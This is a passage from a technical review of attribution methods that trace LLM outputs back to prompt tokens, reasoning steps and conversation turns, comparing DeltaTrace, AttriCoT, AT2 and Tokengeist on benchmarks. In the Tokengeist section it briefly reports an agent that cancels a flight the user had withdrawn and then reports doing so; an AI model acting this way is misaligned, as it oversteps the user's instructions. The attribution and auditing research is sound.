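Liang and colleagues evaluated DeltaTrace on the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace, using RISE and MAS scores, for which lower is better. On Qwen3-8B, it had the lowest RISE score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS score on 11. The table compares it with FlashTrace, averaging over related tasks.

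| Tasks | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles, several keys | 0.178 | 0.215 | 0.261 | 0.308 |
| Needles, several values of one key | 0.107 | 0.078 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| Variable tracking | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.182 | 0.157 |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.446 | 0.332 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.155 |

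The gain is largest on MATH, where earlier methods all scored about the same. DeltaTrace's result shows there was room for improvement, at least on this test. On HotpotQA, by contrast, 0.028 is probably close to the lowest score a 20-step test can give.

DeltaTrace scored worse than FlashTrace on RISE in all three tasks that ask for the numbers belonging to several keys. The gap grew with the number of keys, from 0.072 against 0.068 with two keys to 0.429 against 0.352 with eight. Yet DeltaTrace found more of the planted evidence in the same tasks, with 67% against 46% for two keys and 14% against 8% for eight. The results on the two measures may differ because FlashTrace ranks the keys in the question higher. Masking those keys would hurt the response badly, but they don't count as planted evidence.

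As discussed earlier, these deletion scores favour DeltaTrace because the test uses the same target and mask as the method, and its endpoints are the two runs that DeltaTrace compares. A different mask could change the ranking of the methods. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the top 20% of tokens in each explanation, removed or replaced the rest, and checked how often this preserved the model's prediction better than keeping random tokens. For a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, explanations based on attention beat random tokens 86% of the time when the rest were deleted, but only 43% of the time when the rest were replaced with words from other examples. Across 28 combinations of model and task, changing the procedure moved five across the threshold for positive evidence. Nobody has reported such a check for DeltaTrace.

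Recovery rates don't depend on masking the prompt, so they give more independent support. On variable tracking, DeltaTrace explained only the answer and recovered 88% of the evidence on average, compared with 79% for both Information Flow Routes and AttnLRP, and 77% for FlashTrace with three hops. The lead came mainly from three of the four tasks. On the fourth, a single chain of four assignments, DeltaTrace recovered 71.3% and AttnLRP 70.5%.

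On HotpotQA, when the target was the full response, DeltaTrace found every supporting sentence in 41 of 48 examples, the same number as Information Flow Routes and one fewer than AttnLRP. Some of DeltaTrace's lead on the deletion tests may therefore come from explaining the whole response rather than from its finite-change slopes. Running AttnLRP backward from the whole response's log-probability and scoring it on the same deletion tests would separate the two effects.

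Qwen3.5-9B replaces some of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that keeps a running memory. Each token partly erases and then updates this memory, and later tokens read from it. Information from an early token can therefore reach a late one without direct attention between them. DeltaTrace follows this information by passing slopes backward through each memory update. Several quantities change together at every update, so the method calculates the changes in two orders and averages the resulting slopes.

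On this model, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE score on 9 of 13 tasks and the lower MAS score on 12. Its RISE score was again worse than FlashTrace's on the three tasks with several keys, and was also slightly worse on the longest variable chain. On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace found every supporting sentence in 46 of 48 examples, compared with 28 for FlashTrace, a far wider gap than on Qwen3-8B.

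### Time and memory

On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace with one recursive hop took 12.16 seconds. Peak memory, including the model, was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up roughly 16 GB, so attribution used about 2 to 3 GB with DeltaTrace and 5 GB with FlashTrace.

DeltaTrace saves memory by working through attention in small blocks. It reconstructs the attention weights for one block in both runs, updates the slopes, and reuses the space for the next block. It also recalculates each layer's internal values during the backward pass. The memory it needs beyond the model itself therefore grows in proportion to the text's length. The computation in ordinary attention layers still grows with the square of the length.

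Leave-one-out takes 41 forward passes for forty web pages, according to the formula in *AttriBoT* (2024). DeltaTrace takes two forward passes and one backward pass for any number of pages. But DeltaTrace needs another backward pass for each new target, whereas CAGE and VTRACE can explain other parts of the response from a matrix they have already built.

### The choice of reference

Every DeltaTrace score is relative to the masked prompt. Replacing "5" with the end-of-text marker shows why the response fits a prompt containing "5" better than one with a gap. Replacing it with "6" would instead show why the model wrote "+ 5" rather than "+ 6". Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical and advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. For DNA, they sometimes averaged the scores over several references made by shuffling the sequence.

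A different reference can change the division of credit as well as the total. In the product example, suppose the weight in the masked run is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and everything else, including the original run, stays the same. The change in the product is now 1.3, with 0.2 credited to the weight and 1.1 to the value. The weight's share falls from 50% to 15%.

According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), a DeepLIFT reference should represent a typical, uninformative value. An end-of-text marker carries little information, but hundreds of them in a row are far from typical. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary language models have no good reference because they aren't trained to treat padding or a zero embedding as missing information. It uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask does represent an unknown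 word. For a model like Qwen3-8B, part of $\Delta F$ may reflect how unusual the masked prompt is, and DeltaTrace divides that part among the tokens too. The scores add up correctly for any reference, so the theorem can't be used to check whether the chosen reference is sensible.

One check would be to repeat the attribution with plausible substitute words and see which tokens keep their rank. Each set of substitutes would require another masked run and another backward pass.

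### Dividing a joint effect

The equal split in the product example is a convention. If the weight changes first, it gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the value gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the value changes first, the weight gets 1.2 and the value gets 0.4. Both splits add up to 1.6, so both satisfy the theorem, and DeltaTrace averages them to avoid favouring either order.

Shapley values also average over orders, but DeltaTrace does this separately inside each operation. Chaining these local divisions through dozens of layers doesn't generally give the Shapley values of the prompt tokens. The convention also affects which tokens rank highest. Credit for the attention weight tends to go to text that directs attention, such as the question, while credit for the value goes to text that supplies content. Splitting their joint effect differently could therefore move credit between the question and the evidence.

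Credit can also be misassigned in functions with a single input. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as $i_1 - \max(0,\, i_1 - i_2)$. With inputs of 5 and 3 and a reference of zero for both, the finite-change slope of the max function is 1. The first input then gets 5 − 5 = 0 credit and the second gets 3, although setting either one to zero would reduce the output to zero. Shapley values would give each input 1.5. DeltaTrace uses the same kind of slope for such functions, so it might give no credit to a token the response needed.

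### Evidence stated twice

Masking all the sources together solves one problem with leave-one-out and creates another. Suppose two web pages give the release date that a model reports. The table shows invented log-probabilities for the response when either page is enough, and when the model needs both:

| | Both pages | One page | Neither page | Leave-one-out score for each page | Equal share of the joint drop |
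|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either page is enough | −1 | −1 | −7 | 0 | 3 |
| The model needs both | −1 | −7 | −7 | 6 | 3 |

When either page alone is enough, leave-one-out misses the evidence, but DeltaTrace masks both pages and finds the drop of 6. Edin and colleagues defend this kind of joint test with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers each fire a fatal shot, stopping only one would not save the victim, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither soldier was responsible.

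But the joint drop is also 6 when both pages are needed for the response. If DeltaTrace divides it about equally, each page scores 3 in both cases, and a user can't tell duplicate pages from two pages that are both needed. The division may be uneven, because the pages are at different positions in the prompt. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar result for Shapley values: two AI models with identical responses both get positive credit, even though either could replace the other.

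Attribution scores can mislead a user who wants to fix a bad answer by removing its source. A score of 3 nats suggests that removing the page would make the answer much less probable, but if another page repeats the same error, removing only one changes nothing. The user can check for this by masking the highest-scoring pages separately and in pairs, which takes 15 more forward passes for the top five pages.

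## Sentences and conversation turns as the units of attribution

FlashTrace and DeltaTrace score individual tokens and save time by handling many of them at once. Scoring larger units, such as sentences, reasoning steps or whole conversation turns, also saves time because there are fewer influences to measure, but the scores show less about which words mattered.

### What larger units save

One forward pass with a unit removed measures the effect on every later unit, so a full table of influences among $U$ units takes about $U$ passes, even though the table has roughly $U^2/2$ entries.

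With tokens as the units, the table in the background section's example (a 2,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token response) takes about 7,000 passes and has 22.5 million entries. Splitting the prompt into 100 sentences and the response into 100 steps reduces this to 200 passes and about 15,000 entries. The drawback is that the scores are less detailed. In Anna's problem, "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens and finds 5 more" is a single sentence, so its score can't show whether a reasoning step used the 3, the 4 or the 5.

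Methods that score tokens can also score sentences by combining the token scores, but the rule for combining them varies. In its experiments, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adds them up, which favours long sentences. Walker and Ewetz average them, which can hide one important word. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, divide the sum by the square root of the number of tokens. Suppose the scores total 0.40 in a 4-token sentence and 0.75 in a 25-token sentence. The long sentence ranks first by the sum, but the short one ranks first by the average (0.10 against 0.03) and by the square-root rule (0.20 against 0.15).

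Wang and colleagues use these scores to choose training text. They split long solutions to maths problems into segments at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", and score each token's effect on the correct answer with integrated gradients. For a segment whose $N$ tokens have scores $g_1, \dots, g_N$, they calculate

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |g_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n g_n\right|}{\sum_n |g_n|}.$$

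A segment whose tokens score 3, −2, 1 and 0 has a strength of 3 and a consistency of one third. About 30 to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength. The training method keeps the strongest segments but drops those with a consistency above 0.8, which often only explain a point already settled.

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the chosen segments gave an average accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 44.8% for full solutions, and made its responses 18% shorter. Random segments gave 45.1%, so most of the gain came from the choice of segments. Choosing segments by strength alone also gave 46.9%, so the consistency rule only shortened the responses. When the model sampled its answers instead of always picking the most probable token, accuracy rose less, from 50.9% to 51.7%.

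Wang and colleagues prefer integrated gradients to removing segments because removal underestimates a segment's influence if later text already includes its content. Integrated gradients gradually introduces all the text together, so it can give such a segment some credit. It still can't credit a segment for leading the model to write a later one.

### Removing one step at a time

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, builds the full table of influences for one reasoning trace. It splits the prompt into sentences or lines, and splits the reasoning and the answer at blank lines. If the reasoning has more than 100 steps, it merges neighbouring ones. It then works in three stages:

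1. Remove each unit in turn.
2. Run the model once on each shortened text, and record the average log-probability per token of every remaining unit that the model wrote.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts each unit's log-probability from which earlier units are present.

Let $\ell_t$ be the average log-probability of unit $t$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if unit $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing. The linear model is

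$$\ell_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{j<t} \beta_{j,t}\, z_j,$$

and $\beta_{j,t}$ is the attribution score of unit $j$ for unit $t$.

In its main experiments, AttriCoT removes only one unit at a time and puts no penalty on large coefficients. The fitting equations then have an exact solution, in which each $\beta_{j,t}$ is the drop in $\ell_t$ when unit $j$ is removed. This default version is therefore leave-one-out, applied to every later unit at once.

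Here are invented log-probabilities for Anna's problem:

| Unit removed | "3 times 4 is 12" | "12 + 5 = 17" | Answer "17" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Anna has 3 boxes..." | −2.4 | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| "How many pens..." | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| "3 times 4 is 12" | – | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| "12 + 5 = 17" | – | – | −1.6 |

Five forward passes fill this table and give nine scores. The sentence about Anna scores 1.2 for "12 + 5 = 17" but only 0.1 for the answer, because the reasoning stays in the context when the sentence is removed.

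Averaging over tokens can also hide an effect. If removing a unit lowers the log-probability of one number in a 20-token step by 6 nats and leaves the rest of the step unchanged, the score is only 0.3 nats per token.

The fit matters in a variant called AttriCoT-2x, which doubles the number of passes and uses the extra ones to remove random pairs of units. Removing pairs could reveal redundancy, for example when two sentences state the same total. But 100 units form 4,950 pairs and AttriCoT-2x tries only 100 of them, so it will usually miss any particular pair.

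Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of problems. For each unit the model wrote, they removed the highest-scored earlier units, up to 20% of them, and measured how far its log-probability fell. The area under that curve is the score, so higher is better, unlike RISE. The main rival was the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which measures how much the model's whole next-token distribution shifts. These are the results on the school maths problems of GSM8K:

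| Model | AttriCoT | AttriCoT-2x | Masking | Masking, log of the shift | Best ranking by a prompted model | Attention shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 231.0 | 232.4 | 195.6 | 183.3 | 135.8 | 107.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 216.7 | 218.6 | 181.8 | 169.5 | 153.5 | 111.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 138.6 | 139.7 | 123.4 | 116.1 | 62.1 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 166.6 | 168.0 | 161.3 | 98.5 | 72.1 | 58.3 |

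Wei and colleagues report that AttriCoT improves on masking by up to 15 to 30%. In their table, it improves on the better version of masking, which omits the logarithm, by 3 to 19%. The reported range is closer to the gains over the logarithmic version, which are 19 to 28% on three models and 69% on the fourth. Across all five sets of problems, AttriCoT beat the better version in 19 of 20 comparisons, but it never led by more than 4% on logic puzzles.

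The test also favours AttriCoT because it removes units and measures the drop in log-probability, as AttriCoT does. For the first unit removed, no ranking can beat leave-one-out, which by definition picks the unit with the largest drop. Masking measures a different quantity, so a lower score on this test doesn't make the method wrong.

The attention shortcut in the last column is meant to avoid most of the forward passes. After one ordinary pass, it sets the attention to a unit to zero in a single layer and scales up the remaining weights so they sum to one again. It then sends the result through that layer's feed-forward block and on to the model's output, skipping the layers in between. This takes far less computation, but it leaves out how removing the unit would change the vectors of later units. The shortcut reached only 35 to 51% of AttriCoT's score, even when Wei and colleagues trained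 the shortened network to imitate the full one.

### Why the scores don't multiply along a path

AttriCoT's table looks like the matrix in CAGE, but multiplying its scores along a path may not give the influence that passes through the reasoning. In the pens example, the sentence about Anna scores 1.2 for "12 + 5 = 17", which scores 1.5 for the answer, so the product is 1.8.

The product of the two scores, 1.8, isn't a log-probability. In bits instead of nats, the two scores are 1.73 and 2.16 and their product is 3.75, whereas converting 1.8 nats to bits gives 2.60. How strong the indirect path looks compared with the direct score therefore depends on the choice of units.

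Scores can be multiplied along a chain when each one measures how a change in one quantity changes the next. These two can't, because the first measures how much less probable "12 + 5 = 17" becomes, while the second measures what happens when that sentence is absent. To connect them, we'd need to know what the model would have written instead. It might have written "That makes 17 in total", which would leave the answer the same. Finding out requires running the model again, as Bogdan and colleagues do in their resampling experiments.

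CAGE avoids the problem with units by turning each set of scores into shares. The sentence about Anna would get 1.2 out of a total of 2.1, or 57% of the credit for "12 + 5 = 17". Shares can be multiplied, but the product only divides credit and doesn't predict what would happen if the sentence were missing. CAGE can be run on AttriCoT's table, but the result still depends on CAGE's assumption that influence is transitive.

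### Learning which attention heads to use

Even 200 forward passes per response is a lot for a busy chatbot. AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues that learns how much weight to give each attention head, does the removals once, in training. Its score for a source $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s),$$

where $a_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to all the tokens of $s$, averaged over the target tokens, and $\theta_h$ is the learned weight. A Llama model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such weights.

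AT2 learns its weights from 2,000 example responses. For each response, it runs the model 32 times, each time blocking attention to a random selection of about half the sources. It then adjusts the weights to maximize the correlation between the total score of the remaining sources and the probability the model assigns to the response. This takes about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs at least 32 new passes for every response, so it would use at least as many for 2,000 responses.

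After training, AT2 needs only attention weights. Even if it has to recalculate them, it takes less than half as long as a forward pass.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on what they call thought attribution, which traces a sentence in the final answer to sentences or tokens in the reasoning and the context. They used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on reading-comprehension questions and questions about opinions on global issues. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each response using many removals, and better than gradients or plain averages of attention. Weights learned from general reasoning problems worked about as well as those learned from the test tasks.

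One of the two tests measured how well the summed scores predict the effect of random removals. AT2 is trained to do nearly the same thing, so a good result is expected. The other test removed the five highest-scored sources, which is a somewhat more independent check. When a model answered questions from several passages, dropping the passages AT2 scored low and asking again improved its answers.

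AT2 traces back only one hop, so it can show which reasoning sentence an answer used but not where that sentence came from. It can still serve as the base method for recursive attribution.

### Tracing a conversation turn by turn

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, apply recursive attribution to conversations in which an AI agent talks to a user and calls software tools, such as an airline's booking system. The unit is a turn, which can be a user's message, a message or tool call from the model, or the result that a tool returns. Tokengeist starts from a target span in one of the model's turns:

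1. Use a base method to score every sentence in all earlier turns. Each turn gets the score of its best sentence.
2. Keep the three highest-scored turns and link the target to them.
3. If one of these is a user turn or the system's instructions, stop there.
4. If it's a tool result, add a fixed link to the model's turn that called the tool, and continue from that turn.
5. If the model wrote it, explain the whole turn in the same way.
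6. If another path has already reached the turn, add the new link but don't explain the turn again.

Tracing stops after at most eight links. Tokengeist then prunes the graph, keeping a link only if its score is at least 85% of the highest score among the sources of the same turn.

Step 4 is necessary because the model didn't write the tool result, so there is no attention from that text to explain. The result is there because a call requested it.

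Scoring sentences rather than words improves the results when the base method averages attention. In a small test on 62 targets, this raised the accuracy of the links by about 16 percentage points. Attention often peaks on punctuation and common words, and a single peak has less effect on the score of a whole sentence.

In one airline conversation, the agent tells a customer in turn 28 that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Single-pass attribution scores turn 27 highest, but that turn confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance, so it doesn't help anyone check the claim.

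Tokengeist follows the claim back to turn 24, where the agent combined two facts to decide that the customer was eligible. In turn 23, the customer gave a health reason for cancelling, and this branch stops there because a user wrote the turn. In turn 9, a tool result showed that the booking had insurance. A fixed link leads from that result to the call that requested it, and the trace continues through the lookups to turn 3, where the customer gave a user ID.

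The graph is useful for checking the claim because it separates the evidence from the agent's own conclusion. But it shows turn 3 as a source just as it does turn 23, even though the user ID in turn 3 only helped the agent find the booking and has no bearing on whether the insurance covers illness. This is a limit of using turns as units, and CAGE has a similar problem with sentences that an answer uses only in part.

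Tang and colleagues give a worst case of $O(k^{d})$ calls to the base method, where $k$ is the number of turns kept at each step and $d$ is the maximum depth. With their settings, $k^d$ is $3^8$, or 6,561. This bound is valid but far too high. Tokengeist explains each turn only once, so the worst case grows in proportion to the number of turns. A conversation of 27 turns, the average in their larger dataset, can't need more than 27 calls, and user turns and tool results need none.

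The measured times are consistent with this. With averaged attention as the base method, attributing a target took about 0.6 seconds in the shorter conversations and 1.2 seconds in the longer ones. With ContextCite, which needs 64 forward passes per call, it took 23 and 70 seconds, respectively.

Attention-based tracing could probably be faster still. Tokengeist runs a new pass for each turn it explains, but a turn's attention to earlier text doesn't depend on anything later, so in principle one pass over the whole transcript computes the attention for every turn.

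### How much recursion adds to the trace

To test Tokengeist, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a benchmark of 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations. The conversations come from two existing collections, ConFETTI and TauBench, in which agents use tools to help with tasks such as booking travel or returning purchases. Each target has a reference graph showing which turns it depended on. The longest path in a graph averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench.

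The benchmark has four measures:

- **Edge F1** compares the links in the two graphs. It is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted links that are correct and the share of reference links found.
- **Node F1** does the same for the turns, however they are linked.
- **Source recall** is the share of the reference graph's starting points, such as user messages, that the method finds.
- **Span F1** compares the words that the method picked out within each turn with the reference quotations.

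Suppose the reference graph is a chain of three links, and a method finds only the link nearest the target. That link is correct and is a third of the reference links, so the method's edge F1 is 50%, while its source recall is zero.

These are the scores with averaged attention as the base method, averaged over four open models. The middle column adds the fixed links between tool results and calls to single-pass attribution, without recursion:

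| | Single pass | Single pass with fixed links | Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge F1, ConFETTI | 38.4% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| Edge F1, TauBench | 18.8% | 30.4% | 52.5% |
| Source recall, ConFETTI | 33.7% | 52.0% | 91.9% |
| Source recall, TauBench | 15.4% | 16.2% | 86.9% |

Source recall on TauBench, averaged over this base method and AT2, rose from 18% to 87%. AT2 did better than plain averaging on TauBench with three of the four models, but much worse with Llama, where its edge F1 was 40%, compared with 53% for plain averaging.

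The fixed links account for 57% of the gain in edge F1 on ConFETTI and 34% on TauBench. They also account for nearly a third of the gain in source recall on ConFETTI. Tang and colleagues say the links account for almost none of the gain in source recall, but this is true only on TauBench.

This comparison probably still understates how much the fixed links contribute. Without recursion, Tokengeist can add them only to tool results it finds in the first pass, while recursion reaches more tool results and adds a fixed link for each. These links are almost certain to be correct because the benchmark's rules require a tool result to depend on exactly one call. A version with recursion but no fixed links would show how much the attribution scores contribute on their own.

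A single pass is also at a disadvantage because it returns at most three turns, while Tokengeist's graphs cover an average of about 18 of the 27 or so turns in a TauBench conversation. This difference favors Tokengeist on source recall, which doesn't penalize extra turns. But node F1, which does penalize them, rose from 24% to 68% with Llama, so the gain can't come only from returning more turns. A fairer baseline would let the single pass return as many turns as the recursive graph contains.

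Tang and colleagues also replaced the base method with a simple search for sentences similar in meaning to the target, which uses no information from inside the attributing model. With recursion, its source recall on TauBench rose from 40% to 77%, not far below the 87% for attention. Its edge F1 was only 15%, compared with 53% for attention, which is much better at finding the turns between the starting points and the target. Following the conversation backward is therefore enough to find most of the starting points, even with a poor base method, so high source recall alone is weak evidence that the scores reflect how the model used the text.

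Recursion can also help locate the origin of a mistake. In one conversation, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects the request to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports doing so. The reference graph for that report leads back to the first request, which the agent wrongly followed. With averaged attention, recursion raised the F1 score for finding the turn behind errors of this general kind from 16% to 66%.

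### Reference graphs made by models

GPT-5.4 chose the target spans, and four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, then drew a reference graph for each span. Tang and colleagues usually kept a graph that at least two models agreed on. No person drew a graph from scratch, but one author settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had drawn which graph.

Three authors also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's original graphs and judged 95 correct or nearly correct. Before discussing their verdicts, all three agreed on 64 graphs, though most of the disagreements were about how serious a defect was. The final set has no formatting defects, such as links that run forward in time or quotations that don't appear in the cited turn. In the first version, 19% of the graphs had at least one such defect.

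These checks make the graphs reasonable accounts of where the information came from. But models from one company may share mistakes that agreement among them wouldn't reveal. More importantly, the graphs describe what a careful reader would infer from the transcript, which may not be what the agent used, as in the earlier *Hamlet* example.

MTCABench therefore measures accuracy, not faithfulness. A deletion test on the same conversations could check whether the turns Tokengeist finds affect the response. The test would have to regenerate the turns between the deleted turn and the response, because in a fixed transcript they would still contain any information repeated from the deleted turn.

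### When a different model reads the transcript

GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns in the TauBench conversations, and its weights aren't public, so Tokengeist runs the transcript through an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B and uses that model's attention instead. The result shows which turns Llama attends to when it processes GPT-4.1's text. GPT-4.1 may have relied on other turns when it wrote that text.

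To see whether this matters, Tang and colleagues had Llama and Qwen rewrite the agent's turns and then attribute their own text. Recursion still helped, raising Llama's edge F1 from 32% to 59% on TauBench. But the models reproduced only 44 to 51% of the original tool calls, so the test covers a smaller set of targets with shorter chains. It also uses reference graphs based on the text, so it can't show whether Llama's attention matches GPT-4.1's reasons.

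*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) also uses small open models to explain a closed agent, but lets the user ask about one aspect of an action. For example, when an agent cancels a reservation, the reason may come from the airline's policy, while the reservation number came from the customer's request. The method writes an alternative action without the part the user asked about and measures how sensitive the small model's preference between the two actions is to each earlier token. It then raises the scores of tokens related to the user's question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes for leave-one-out.

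On 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's actions, the results depended heavily on the choice of small model. With a 2-billion-parameter Granite model, the method ranked the correct source first 57% of the time, against 38% for the best alternative. With a Qwen model of the same size, it did so 38% of the time, below leave-one-out at 45%. Three small models together, with another language model to settle disagreements, found the correct source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large commercial model analyzing the transcript directly. Liu and colleagues say they trace the basis visible in the transcript, not the cause inside the agent.

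Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured that difference. They gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded how each model's preference between the two answers changed. For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, the open model's preferences explained 67% of the variation in the closed model's preferences, but the effects of removing sentences from the open model's passages explained only 40% of the variation in the same effects for the closed model. This second figure ranged from 3% to 56% across pairs, so two models can often agree on an answer while relying on different sentences.

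Averaged attention, the base method behind many of Tokengeist's best results, was very similar across the open models. In a typical pair, one model's attention explained 90% of the variation in the other's. But the open models' attention explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how closed models responded when text was removed. This may be partly because attention weights are never negative, while removing a sentence can push a model toward either answer. Even so, if attention in several open models highlights the same turns in a GPT-4.1 transcript, that is little evidence that GPT-4.1 relied on those turns.

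A closely related model makes a better substitute. Two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters had the most similar removal effects, with one model's effects explaining 83% of the variation in the other's. Closed models rarely have an open relative that close, and users often can't check how good a substitute is because the check requires the closed model's log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose providers don't reveal any.
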